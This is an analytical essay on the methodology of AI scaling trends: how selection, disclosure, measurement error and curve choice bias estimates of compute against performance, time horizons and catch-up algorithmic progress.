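Although the revision covered more papers, the number of COCO models with hardware figures fell from 33 to 13, before conversion added seven. At least 20 of the original points therefore either left the dataset or stopped counting as hardware figures. The 2022 formula for hardware burden also explicitly counts pre-training and fine-tuning, while the 2020 formula listed only processors, speed and time. Neither version applies the old definition to the new data, so the two papers don't show how much of the fall from 50 to 16 came from different models and how much from different accounting. The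 SQuAD results are harder still to compare because the revision switched to a stricter way of scoring answers.

One early reader, reviewing the 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues that August, thought the data might be too sparse to be useful. He pointed to a panel where compute and performance were negatively related among the smaller models, and the upward slope came almost entirely from three outliers at the top right. With so few large models, one more could have changed the line considerably. Large models are also the ones whose inclusion in the data depends most on what a few labs choose to disclose.

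### From 10^32 to 10^23

The projected compute needed to reach 30% error on COCO fell from 10^32 FLOP in the 2020 version to 10^23 FLOP in the revision, a billionfold decrease. The 2020 figure is converted from gigaflops.

The best error in the projection table improved from 46.7% to 38.7%, the exponent fell from about 50 to 16, and the fitted line's compute estimate for the best error fell from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP.

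To get from 46.7% to 30%, the error has to fall by a factor of 1.56, and 1.56^50 is a few billion. Start from 38.7% instead and the factor is only 1.29, so even with the old exponent the multiple drops to about 340,000. That removes four of the nine orders of magnitude. Switching to an exponent of 16 brings the multiple down to about 60, which removes nearly four more, and the lower starting compute removes the last one. The shares depend on the order of the steps. If the exponent changes first, it accounts for between six and seven orders of magnitude and the better starting error for little more than one. (The revision's own data table has the best COCO model at 36.7% error, two points better than the start of its projection. With an exponent of 16, that discrepancy is worth a factor of about 2.3 in compute.)

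For ImageNet, the projected compute for 5% error fell from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, even though the headline exponent worsened from 9 to 12, which would suggest a higher projection. The projection fell because it is based on the hardware regression, whose exponent improved from 14 to 10.8.

The lower starting errors also allow a crude backtest of the 2020 trends. The 2020 COCO line implied that cutting error from 46.7% to 38.7% would take roughly 10,000 times more compute. The field reached 38.7% within two years, and the revision assigns that error a tenth of the compute that the old version assigned to 46.7%. On CoNLL, where the best error fell from 6.5% to 5.4%, the 2020 exponent also implied a factor of about 10,000, but the two versions' compute figures differ by a factor of ten. On ImageNet, it implied a factor of about 30, but the compute figures show no visible change. The compute figures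 are rounded to the nearest power of ten, come from fitted lines and rest on shifting definitions, so the ImageNet miss may mean nothing, but the other two are too big to be explained by rounding. In all three cases, the old trend overstated the compute that the next improvement would take.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to reach the targets by spending the projected amounts. They offered the projections as a measure of how much more efficient methods would have to become. But in an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2021), quoted by Mind Matters (2021), they wrote that recent gains might suggest 5% error on ImageNet by 2025, with a training run that emitted as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

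By mid-2022 the field had reached neither of the nearer targets, 5% error on ImageNet and 30% on COCO. The records were 9.0% on ImageNet, set by the CoCa model, and 36.7% on COCO. Comparing the two versions can therefore test the projected path towards the targets, and the 2020 line failed that test on COCO, but it can't test the compute projected for the targets themselves. The revision's figure for 5% on ImageNet, 10^26 FLOP at a cost of about $1 billion, is no longer outlandish for a training run, since labs spend similar sums on general-purpose language models. If nobody spends that much on image classification, there will be no ImageNet results at that scale, whatever that much compute could have achieved.

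### Branwen's objection

Within a week of the paper's appearance, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows scaling research closely, criticized its whole approach. He was amazed that a paper about how performance scales with compute had collected haphazard data points from other people's papers and left out what he saw as the entire literature of precise, controlled experiments on scaling up fixed architectures.

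Branwen was right about the omission. The 2020 reference list contains neither the scaling-law paper by Kaplan's team, released that January, nor *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* from 2017. The 2022 revision cites both and adds a section comparing its approach with thirteen other studies. When a reader of the revision accused Branwen of criticising a paper he hadn't read, he replied that the comparison did not exist when he wrote his criticism. The comparison did not much impress him, but he granted that the paper now at least acknowledged the earlier work and tried to defend its different approach.

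The objection is strong as a point about method. The COCO exponent shows what can happen when nobody holds the method fixed. It fell by two thirds between versions, and nobody can say exactly why, because the points came from dozens of teams with different setups. When Hoffmann's team disagreed with Kaplan's, researchers could at least compare the training runs.

It is less clear that the omission made the paper too pessimistic, although people tend to use the criticism to argue that it did. Kaplan's exponent for language-model loss, 0.050, is a twentieth power in Thompson's terms. Applied naively, it would have given bleaker projections than the ninth or twelfth power for ImageNet. The comparison doesn't mean much, since loss and classification error are different quantities with different floors. That difference also limits the objection, because Thompson's team couldn't have learned from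 the controlled language experiments of early 2020 what slope to expect for object detection.

### Scaling up and scaling down

Thompson and colleagues respond with two arguments in the revision. One is that pooled data captures innovations a single team would miss. Kaplan's team, for example, studied only language models trained with one optimiser, Adam.

If so, the pooled line should rise faster than the line for any one family of models. The team expected this and did not find it. Some families improved more slowly than the field, but ResNet and NASNet, two well-known families of image classifiers, improved faster. NASNet's exponent was 5.3, which means that halving the error took about 40 times the compute, compared with thousands of times for the field as a whole.

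Their second argument is meant to explain this. A team often starts from a polished large model and then makes smaller versions of it. Suppose the large model has 10% error. At the field's exponent of 12.2, a good model with a hundredth of the compute would have about 14.6% error. If the smaller version is poor and has 20% error, the exponent for this family is 6.6. The family then seems to scale nearly twice as well as the field, but only because its small model is poor. In the revision's extreme example, an imaginary model that becomes useless if its training loses a single operation would appear to scale extremely well.

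This is a real hazard, and it is closely related to selection, because weak results at the low end make the slope look better. It arises when researchers tune the recipe at one size and use it unchanged at others, whether they work upwards or downwards. If they tune it on the large model, the small ones suffer and the slope is too steep. Tuning on small models makes the slope too shallow, because the large ones suffer. The remedy is to tune at every size, or to predict a larger model's performance from smaller ones before training it. Hoffmann's team did something close to the latter with Chinchilla, and the particle-physics study did exactly that. Both are controlled experiments that scale up as Thompson's team asks. The argument from Thompson's team is a good objection to reading a trend off the published sizes of ResNet, but a weak one to the kind of research Branwen had in mind.

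The NASNet case also has a weakness. Thompson and colleagues extended NASNet's line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, and got an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record. They argue that NASNets probably don't scale up that well, because nobody sees them beating the record easily. They may be right, since a line with no minimum error built in will eventually predict an error that is too low, whichever end of the model family the researchers started from. But if nobody trained a NASNet of that size, perhaps because researchers had moved on to newer designs, they are treating a missing result as a bad one.

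EfficientNet, another family of image classifiers, is a better test because its models are at or near the best known performance at most levels of compute. The team itself says that poor small models don't explain its slope. Its exponent is 12.3, nearly the same as the field's 12.2, which the team takes as a sign that EfficientNet may combine many of the innovations used across the field.

The match may also be a problem, because the two slopes shouldn't be equal. EfficientNet is one family of models, so its slope should reflect compute alone, while the field's should also include years of innovation. The proper comparison is with the regression that includes the year, which gives an exponent of 15.5 with a 95% interval of 13.3 to 18.5. EfficientNet's exponent of 12.3 is below that interval, which implies better returns to compute.

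So the pooled data may understate how much extra compute improves the results of a fixed method. The slope would flatten if small models had to be unusually good to get into the dataset, or if the compute figures were noisy. Evidence from one model family isn't enough to establish this, and EfficientNet may simply scale better than most designs. Its exponent is also calculated from operations per pass, so the comparison holds only if its larger versions trained for about as many passes as its smaller ones.

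## How do publication and disclosure decide which results can be counted?

Most training runs never appear on a plot of compute against performance. A run is included only if the lab finishes and reports it, the score is good enough to publish, the lab used the benchmark that the analyst chose, someone can work out the compute, and the compiler of the dataset accepts the model. These filters remove runs from different parts of the plot, so they don't all bias the slope of the fitted trend in the same direction.

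### Runs that never reach a paper

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, revealed their computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that training the models they released made up less than half of those costs. Much of the rest presumably went to experiments that outsiders never see.

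Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) point out in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that trial runs are usually smaller than the final run. Labs use trial runs to choose settings and drop the ones that do badly. On a plot of performance against compute, the missing points are therefore mostly at the bottom left. The small models that remain perform better than small models in general, which flattens the slope.

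Labs can also withhold results from large training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the compute of the largest models had doubled every 10.7 months since 2016, compared with every 5.9 months for ordinary models, and listed undisclosed large models among the possible reasons for the difference. Leaving out disappointing large runs makes the fitted trend of performance against compute steeper, while leaving out the best ones makes it flatter, and outsiders usually can't tell which has happened.

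A lab that trains the same model several times may report only the best run. If results are normally distributed, the best of two runs averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. If labs made the same number of attempts at every scale, this would raise the line without changing its slope. But ten attempts at a small model cost little, and few labs can afford a second attempt at their largest. Suppose the number of attempts falls from ten to five, three, two and one over the five levels of compute in the invented example, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 units of performance. Reporting the best run then lowers the slope from 1 to 0.93, so one more unit of performance seems to take 12 times the compute instead of 10.

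Readers can rarely check for this. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that choose, for each input, which parts of a model to run or which of several models to use. Three quarters of the studies with an empirical comparison reported no repeated runs, random seeds or intervals for their main results.

### The bar for publication

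Many papers have to beat earlier results to be published, so the score they need rises as the field improves. Because compute rises over the same years, this rising threshold distorts a simple fit of performance against compute less than a fixed minimum score would. But it can distort the fit more once the analyst tries to control for time.

Suppose methods are equally good in two periods. Labs train models at x = 0, 1 and 2 in the first period and at x = 2, 3 and 4 in the second, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute. Each level has one disappointing, one typical and one good model, and the true slope is 1. Reviewers accept only models with a performance of at least 1 in the first period and at least 3 in the second. Twelve of the eighteen models pass, and a line fitted through them has a slope of 0.82. If the analyst adds a term for the period, the slope drops to 0.50, because the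 threshold is fixed within each period and the smallest models must be good to pass it. The regression also estimates that methods improved by one unit in the second period, although they didn't improve.

Thompson and colleagues fitted an ImageNet trend whose slope fell when they added the year of publication as a proxy for better methods. Some of that fall could instead have come from a rise in the performance needed to publish, although their data can't show how much.

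Papers that advertise efficiency have to meet a different standard, because their models need to beat others of about the same size. If that standard is equally strict for large and small models, it changes the height of the fitted line but not its slope.

### The choice of benchmark

A published model can be included in a trend only if it has a score on the benchmark used to fit that trend. Mai and colleagues counted 228 named benchmarks in their 2,289 studies. The most common, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, appeared in 463 studies, so an analyst who fits a trend to any single benchmark can use at most about a fifth of the studies.

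The remaining fifth is unlikely to be random, because authors often pick their tests after seeing some results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 datasets. They varied the datasets, the performance measure, how failed runs were handled and how results were averaged, to show how much the ranking of the methods could change. They warn that this freedom, combined with selective reporting, produces over-optimistic conclusions, even from researchers who do not intend to cheat.

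The effect of selective reporting on the slope depends on whether small teams or large labs have more freedom to omit poor results. A team with a small model may report only the tests on which it can compete, which removes low scores at low compute and flattens the fitted line. A large lab can run dozens of tests and leave the poor results out of its announcement, which removes low scores at high compute and steepens the line. Both probably happen, and the balance may differ between benchmarks.

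### Who discloses compute?

Besiroglu and colleagues had 151 image-recognition models whose authors had reported enough to infer the compute. They expected any bias from this selection to make the returns to compute look too high, partly because teams with expensive runs probably work harder to use their hardware well. This effect would remain even with full disclosure, because the large runs would still be better optimised.

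The bias was expected to be small for several reasons. Leading conferences require or encourage authors to describe their hardware, most teams train with similar software, and a second way of estimating compute brought in models that the first would have missed. The argument about conferences was reasonable for academic image recognition in 2022, but it is much weaker for companies that announce a model without submitting a paper.

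Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An analyst must therefore guess some of the inputs to either standard compute calculation, from chip time or from parameters and tokens. For several of the largest recent systems, the only available compute figures are outside estimates. The exact split between disclosed and estimated figures among the leading models of 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish, but Epoch's database labels compute figures by estimation method, so an analyst can count how many of each a particular fit uses.

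These estimates can be very rough. The figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of training time and hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* classes it as "Speculative", with a 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction, so the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

When even second-hand details about a model are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, using models with known compute, and then finds the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. For leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. Epoch advises analysts to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute, because the estimates already depend on an assumed relationship between the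 two.

That advice is right, but following it brings back the missing-data problem. Most models without usable details come from secretive, well-funded labs. If those labs get more performance out of the same compute than others do, leaving their models out removes points with high compute and high performance, which flattens the fitted slope. Keeping them in would also hide the labs' advantage, because it would place their models on a line fitted to other labs' models.

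### Whom the collector lets in

Sevilla and colleagues assembled a dataset of 123 "milestone" systems. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being historically important. Models from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the team used its own judgement for those. The team warned that the dataset was "biased in a number of important ways".

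Their trend plots compute against publication date, so its slope measures how fast compute grew, not how much performance improved with compute. They expected less-cited papers to use less compute. Adding such papers evenly across all years would lower the line without changing its slope. But obscure papers from decades ago are hard to find, so a larger dataset would gain mostly recent small models, and compute before 2010 would seem to have doubled slightly more slowly. In recent years, adding more ordinary models would instead shorten the average doubling time, because compute doubled faster in those models.

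The effect of an inclusion rule also depends on which variables are being fitted. Sevilla and colleagues dropped five systems whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of others from about the same time, but by default kept the unusually large ones. This can bias the slope of a trend in compute over time, because the rule selects on the outcome. It is mostly harmless in a regression of performance on compute, where compute is the predictor. Anyone who reuses the dataset for a different question therefore has to reassess the bias.

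Epoch AI's database grew out of that study. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can now qualify as notable through more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance or the staff's judgement. It can also qualify on training cost alone, if that cost exceeds both $1 million and 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model to date.

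A large model can therefore be included whatever its score, but a small one must stand out in some way. In the fifteen-model example, suppose every model with x of 3 or more qualifies by cost, and any other model qualifies only if it has the highest score at its level of x. The slope falls to 0.69, as it did with a minimum score of 2. The real effect is probably smaller, because a small model may be notable for its users or its record on another task, and neither makes it unusually good on the benchmark being plotted.

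Epoch gives *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* as an example of a paper that fails its notability test. The paper uses small models, has few citations and makes no attempt at a record, because its purpose is to study scaling. Excluding it does not weaken the database as a list of important models, but an analyst who uses only the notable models loses some of the cleanest evidence about slopes.

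Which results are counted also depends on when the data are collected. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can take months. If prominent models tend to score higher, the newest models in the data will at first overstate how well new models perform in general. The newest models also tend to use the most compute, so a line fitted today may be a little steeper than one fitted a year from now to models from the same period.

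### Tests of selective reporting

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* used a chi-squared test on 1,122 comparisons, about 39% of which reported a numerical cost, and found no link between good results and reporting a cost. With a sample this size, a gap of more than about seven percentage points in reporting rates between comparisons with good results and the rest would be hard to reconcile with that finding. The true precision is lower, because the full dataset of 2,507 comparisons comes from only 268 papers, and comparisons from the same paper tend to be alike in whether they report a cost.

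The test also leaves out any papers whose authors omitted compute use because the figure was embarrassing. Manso, Fu and Thompson, who compiled the data, had already screened 880 papers and kept only those that reported performance and gave at least some indication of how much compute they used.

Other counts in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* suggest that papers give numerical costs more often where AI compares well on cost. AI cost no more than the method it replaced in 86% of comparisons with scientific simulations, but it cost more in 83% of comparisons with traditional statistics. Numerical costs were available for 46% of the simulation comparisons and 36% of the statistics comparisons. A simple test of that difference gives p of about 0.002, again ignoring that some comparisons come from the same paper. People who run simulations may just be used to recording run times. But the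 comparisons with numerical costs also include fewer in which the AI method was both worse and more expensive. If the same happened with training compute, the plot would lose points at the bottom right and the slope would steepen.

Mai and colleagues tested another filter, formal publication, by comparing studies in named journals and conferences with preprints. They found that 78.8% of the published studies and 73.5% of the preprints reported better quality than their own baseline. After adjustment for year and type of system, the odds ratio for reporting better quality was 1.33 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). The odds ratio for reporting lower compute was 0.97 (0.77 to 1.20). Journals and conferences seem to favour gains in quality but not savings in compute.

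A filter this weak would barely change a trend. An odds ratio of 1.33 means that the odds of appearing in a named venue are about a quarter lower for a study without a quality gain than for a study with one. In the fifteen-model example, if a quarter of the disappointing models were missing from the two lowest levels of compute and none from the others, the slope would fall from 1 to 0.97.

The comparison starts with preprints, so it can't detect results that nobody wrote up. Nearly half of the studies described at least one outcome that was mixed or worse than the baseline, so authors do report some unfavorable results. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the suppression of whole studies.

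The most worrying finding for compute trends is how often the reviewed studies omit compute results. Among systems that pick one component or model for each input, 19% of studies didn't report whether compute rose or fell. Among systems that blend several, 47% didn't. The blending systems also claimed better quality more often, in 86% of the studies that reported on it, against 68% for the others. Efficiency results were missing from 397 studies whose methods added computation or were claimed to be efficient. These studies mostly compare the resources needed to run a system, not training FLOPs, but they are direct evidence that missing compute figures can go together with good scores.

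### Errors in the compute figures

Selection removes points from the plot, while measurement error moves them sideways. Let e be the random error in the logarithm of estimated compute. Least squares divides the covariance between compute and performance by the variance of compute. Random error adds to the variance but not to the covariance, so the fitted slope is on average

b · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

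If true log compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the error in estimating it has a standard deviation of 0.5 (typically a mistake of about a factor of three), the multiplier is 2.25/2.5, or 0.90. A true exponent of 0.10 is then estimated as 0.09, which more than doubles the compute that seems necessary to halve the error rate.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% ranges. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, each grade implies a multiplier, shown here for a dataset with a wide spread of compute and one with a narrow spread.

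| Epoch's grade | 90% range, either way | Standard deviation of error | Multiplier, wide spread (1.5) | Multiplier, narrow spread (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Likely | 10× | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | 31× | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade implies. Even so, the last column is a reason for caution when studying only the largest models, such as those in Epoch AI's category for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Choosing models by their true compute would be harmless in itself, but it narrows the range of compute, so the same errors in the compute figures distort a fitted trend more.

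The formula assumes that estimates scatter randomly around the true value. This assumption fails if an analyst gives every undisclosed model of a certain type the average compute for that type, because the true values then scatter around the estimate. Such errors do not shrink the slope, provided that the average is right and the models' differences from it are unrelated to performance. Guesses based on "typical" training runs contain some error of this kind, so the multipliers in the table probably overstate the shrinkage for the most speculative figures.

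Errors that change with scale can make the slope too steep or too shallow. Epoch puts typical hardware utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. Suppose small runs achieve 30% and large ones 50%, but the analyst assumes 40% for all. A true range of four orders of magnitude then appears to be 3.78, which makes the slope about 6% too steep. Besiroglu and colleagues had this kind of bias in mind when they argued that differences in utilisation were minor next to the variation in compute.

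Sevilla and colleagues compared different methods on the same models and judged most of their compute estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. To include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 each time they resampled the data. This works when compute is on the vertical axis, because random error there widens the interval without biasing the slope. In a regression of performance on compute, the errors already in the estimates flatten the slope, and the same procedure would flatten it further by adding more.

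## What do results that do not yet exist do to the trend?

No dataset can include a training run larger than the largest so far. This cut-off depends only on compute, so, as with the fifteen invented models, it doesn't bias the slope of the fitted line if the true trend is straight. If the trend also stays straight beyond the data, the error from extrapolating can be fairly small. For the fifteen models, the standard error of the predicted performance would then be 0.68 units at a hundred times the compute of the largest models, and about 1 unit at ten thousand times.

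Data are also sparser for the newest models, because people have had little time to test them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It excludes models with fewer than four scores, as does Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach. A new model is therefore missing from the trend until it has four scores. If reaching four scores depends only on a model's age, the slope stays unbiased, but the newest models in the fit have the least certain capability estimates and some of the strongest influence on the line.

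### Five curves through three points

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so as compute grows it often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Suppose the true relationship is

score = 1 / (1 + 10^(3 − x))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in relative units. Models at x = 0, 1 and 2 then score 0.1%, 1.0% and 9.1%. An analyst who has only these three wants to know what a model at x = 4, with a hundred times the compute of the largest, would score.

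| Curve fitted to the three scores | Largest miss within the data | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 points | 17% |
| Power law for the error rate | 2.5 points | 16% |
| Exponential growth in the score | 0.1 points | 840% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50% | 0.1 points | 48% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% (the truth) | 0 | 91% |

The straight line is off by 74 percentage points at x = 4, although it is never off by more than 2.4 points within the data. A long enough test would show that the line and the power law fit poorly, but it would not separate the other three curves. These three curves differ by about 0.1 points, while a score of 9% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

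Well below its midpoint m, an S-curve with ceiling A is almost exactly A × 10^(x − m). Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint about 0.3 to the left gives nearly the same scores for small models, so those scores don't determine the ceiling. Ho and colleagues had a version of this problem with new benchmarks, on which few models do well. They suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because most of the scores lie on the flat early part of the curve.

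*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get more information from small models by testing them with hints of varying strength. It fits one S-curve to all the results, then sets the hint strength to zero to predict how larger models will score. In the example, a hint equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute would lift the three scores to 9%, 50% and 91%, which would show the steep part of the curve and where it starts to level off. The simplest form of this method assumes that a hint is equivalent to the same increase in compute for a small model as for a large one.

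The right formula can also depend on which part of the range the data cover. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) considered a power law that approaches a ceiling, but the fit recovered the correct ceiling only when it used the high-compute part of the data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The study used an S-curve instead because it aimed to predict long runs from short ones. The two formulas agree at high compute. In the example, once x is well above 3, the error rate is close to 10^(3 − x), a power law with an exponent of 1.

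*Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) describes the same limitation for loss. A simple power law fits the middle of the range, but not the early transition from random guessing or the later one to the irreducible loss. The review also cites a finding that it is hard to predict from smaller models where a trend will break.

### When a benchmark nears its ceiling

The straight line was far too low because the steep part of the curve lay beyond the data. If the models are at x = 2, 3 and 4 instead, they score 9%, 50% and 91%, and a line through them predicts 132% at x = 5, where the true score is 99%. A score of 132% is obviously impossible, but a ceiling below 100% can cause a similar mistake that is much harder to notice.

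The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had such a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates the benchmark's error rate at 43% for its three easier tiers, which implies a maximum score of about 57%. Suppose scores follow the S-curve from the example but level off at 57%. The models at x = 2, 3 and 4 then score 5%, 29% and 52%. An analyst who fits an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 85% at x = 5, but the actual score is 56%. Epoch rescales scores to allow for known errors, which solves the problem if the error rate is right.

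Setting the ceiling too low causes the opposite error. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the curve levelled off at 80%. The paper attributes this to the fit and the nature of the test, and notes that no model in its data scored higher. It then used the same ceiling for each step of multi-step tasks, where a model must get every step right, so the best possible success rate on a ten-step task is 0.8^10, or 11%. With a ceiling of 95% it would be 60%. The 11% limit is a strong claim about what any model could do, but it depends on a ceiling that may only reflect which models were in the dataset.

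*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR estimated much faster progress after a 2026 update that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Removing the flawed tasks may account for part of the increase, so the increase doesn't measure how much the old ceiling on task length had lowered the estimates.

### 10^33 operations or 10^92?

Thompson and colleagues published two sets of projections in 2022, because two curves fitted their data about equally well but led to very different forecasts. One curve is the power law, and in the other, which they call exponential, compute grows exponentially with performance.

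| Curve | ImageNet error of 9% (the record in 2022) | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^33 |
| Exponential | 10^24 FLOP | 10^30 | 10^92 |

The curves differ by a factor of ten at the edge of the data and by a factor of 10^59 at 1% error. The power law's projection for 1% error varies by a factor of about 500 across the 95% interval for its exponent, so an analyst who reports only that interval leaves out nearly all the uncertainty.

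The fit statistics don't settle whether the power law or the exponential form describes the trend better. In the regressions on operation counts, R² is 0.71 for the power law and 0.62 for the exponential form. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the power-law regression predicts the logarithm of the error rate and the exponential one predicts the error rate itself.

The exponential regression also seems to describe a different curve from the exponential projection. In the regression, error falls by 3.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 9% to 1% takes about 270 times the compute, and the error reaches zero at about 500 times. The projected figures instead match a curve where compute grows exponentially with 1/error, so each further cut in error takes far more compute than the last. The regression line accounts for much of the variation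 among existing models, but it can't hold at every level of compute because it reaches zero error. Depending on the curve, 1% error takes hundreds of times, ten billion times, or 10^68 times the compute of the 2022 record.

### An S-curve for time horizons

A more recent dispute concerns METR's time horizons, which are plotted against release date instead of compute. METR fitted exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fit implied that progress would soon stop.

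The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's curve. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Minimising errors in the horizon itself gives most weight to the longest horizons, which belong to the newest models, so the shape of the fitted curve depends heavily on a few points.

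Ge and colleagues also show why a steady exponential trend is weak evidence against a plateau. If capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and levelling off at a different time, it grows exponentially at first. Growth slows a little as each technology matures, but stops only when the last one levels off. They suggest that training language models to reason step by step took over as gains from larger models slowed. On this account, the exponential trend continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving, which past data can't guarantee.

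They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to predict a plateau, and METR's plot still showed exponential growth when METR added Claude Mythos in May 2026 (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Forecasters can also underestimate growth. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of time horizons that already looked too low by early March.

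The units on the vertical axis also affect the choice of curve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that is straight in the logarithm of human time may bend when measured by difficulty, and extending the two would give different forecasts.

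### How quickly do cheaper models catch up?

Missing future results also affect estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. After a model reaches a capability level, other developers usually match it with less compute, which is often called catch-up progress. Developers have had years to match old levels but only weeks or months to match recent ones.

Results that do not yet exist can make the estimated trend too fast or too slow, depending on how the analyst treats performance levels that nobody has yet matched with less compute. Suppose developers eventually match every level with a tenth of the original compute, taking 6 months for a third of the levels, 12 months for another third and 24 months for the rest. The compute needed then falls by 2, 1 or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, an average of 1.17, or a factor of about 15 a year. Nine months after models first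 reach a set of new levels, developers have matched only the quickest third. An analyst who leaves out the unmatched levels estimates a factor of 100 a year, while one who counts them as showing no progress estimates a factor of about 5.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an analysis of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. At each score level, it picks out the record models, those that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

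| Score level | Period from first to last record | Record models | Fall in compute per year | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 15.7× | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 10.9× | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 16.6× | 8 |
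| 35 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 25.9× | 8 |
| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16.5× | 8 |
| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 11.3× | 0 |
| 60 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |
| 65 | September 2025 | 1 | none | 0 |

The weighted average is 57× a year, rounded to "60×" in the title, and the median is 16× a year. The analyst chose the weights by judgement.

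Two features of the method push the estimate upwards. A level that nobody has matched with less compute, such as 65, has no slope and is left out of the estimate. Each fitted line also ends at the latest record, so the time since then doesn't count. At level 10, the last record dates from April 2024. The fitted line implies that compute fell by a factor of a little over 100 in 13 months, or 70-fold a year. Spread over the whole period to September 2025, the same fall is about 6-fold a year.

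The results by level partly fit this reasoning. At the three levels with more than two years between the first and last record, the fall was 9 to 16 times a year. At all six levels with 7 to 13 months between those records, the fall was faster, at least 16.5 times a year. However, most of the shorter periods are also more recent, so progress may really have sped up, perhaps because of reasoning models.

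Levels 50, 55 and 60 don't fit the pattern, because they had the shortest follow-up, less than two months, but show some of the slowest falls. However, each of these slopes comes from two models released a few weeks apart, and one extra model can change it enormously. When the analysis included models with less certain compute figures, Grok 4 became the first model to reach level 50, and the estimated fall there jumped from 2 times to more than 10^16 times a year. Ho and colleagues also warn about a comparison with Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute, which a careless analyst could report as an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

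Those levels have no weight in the headline figure, so they can't explain it. The figure depends heavily on level 45. Removing that level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 times a year but barely changes the median.

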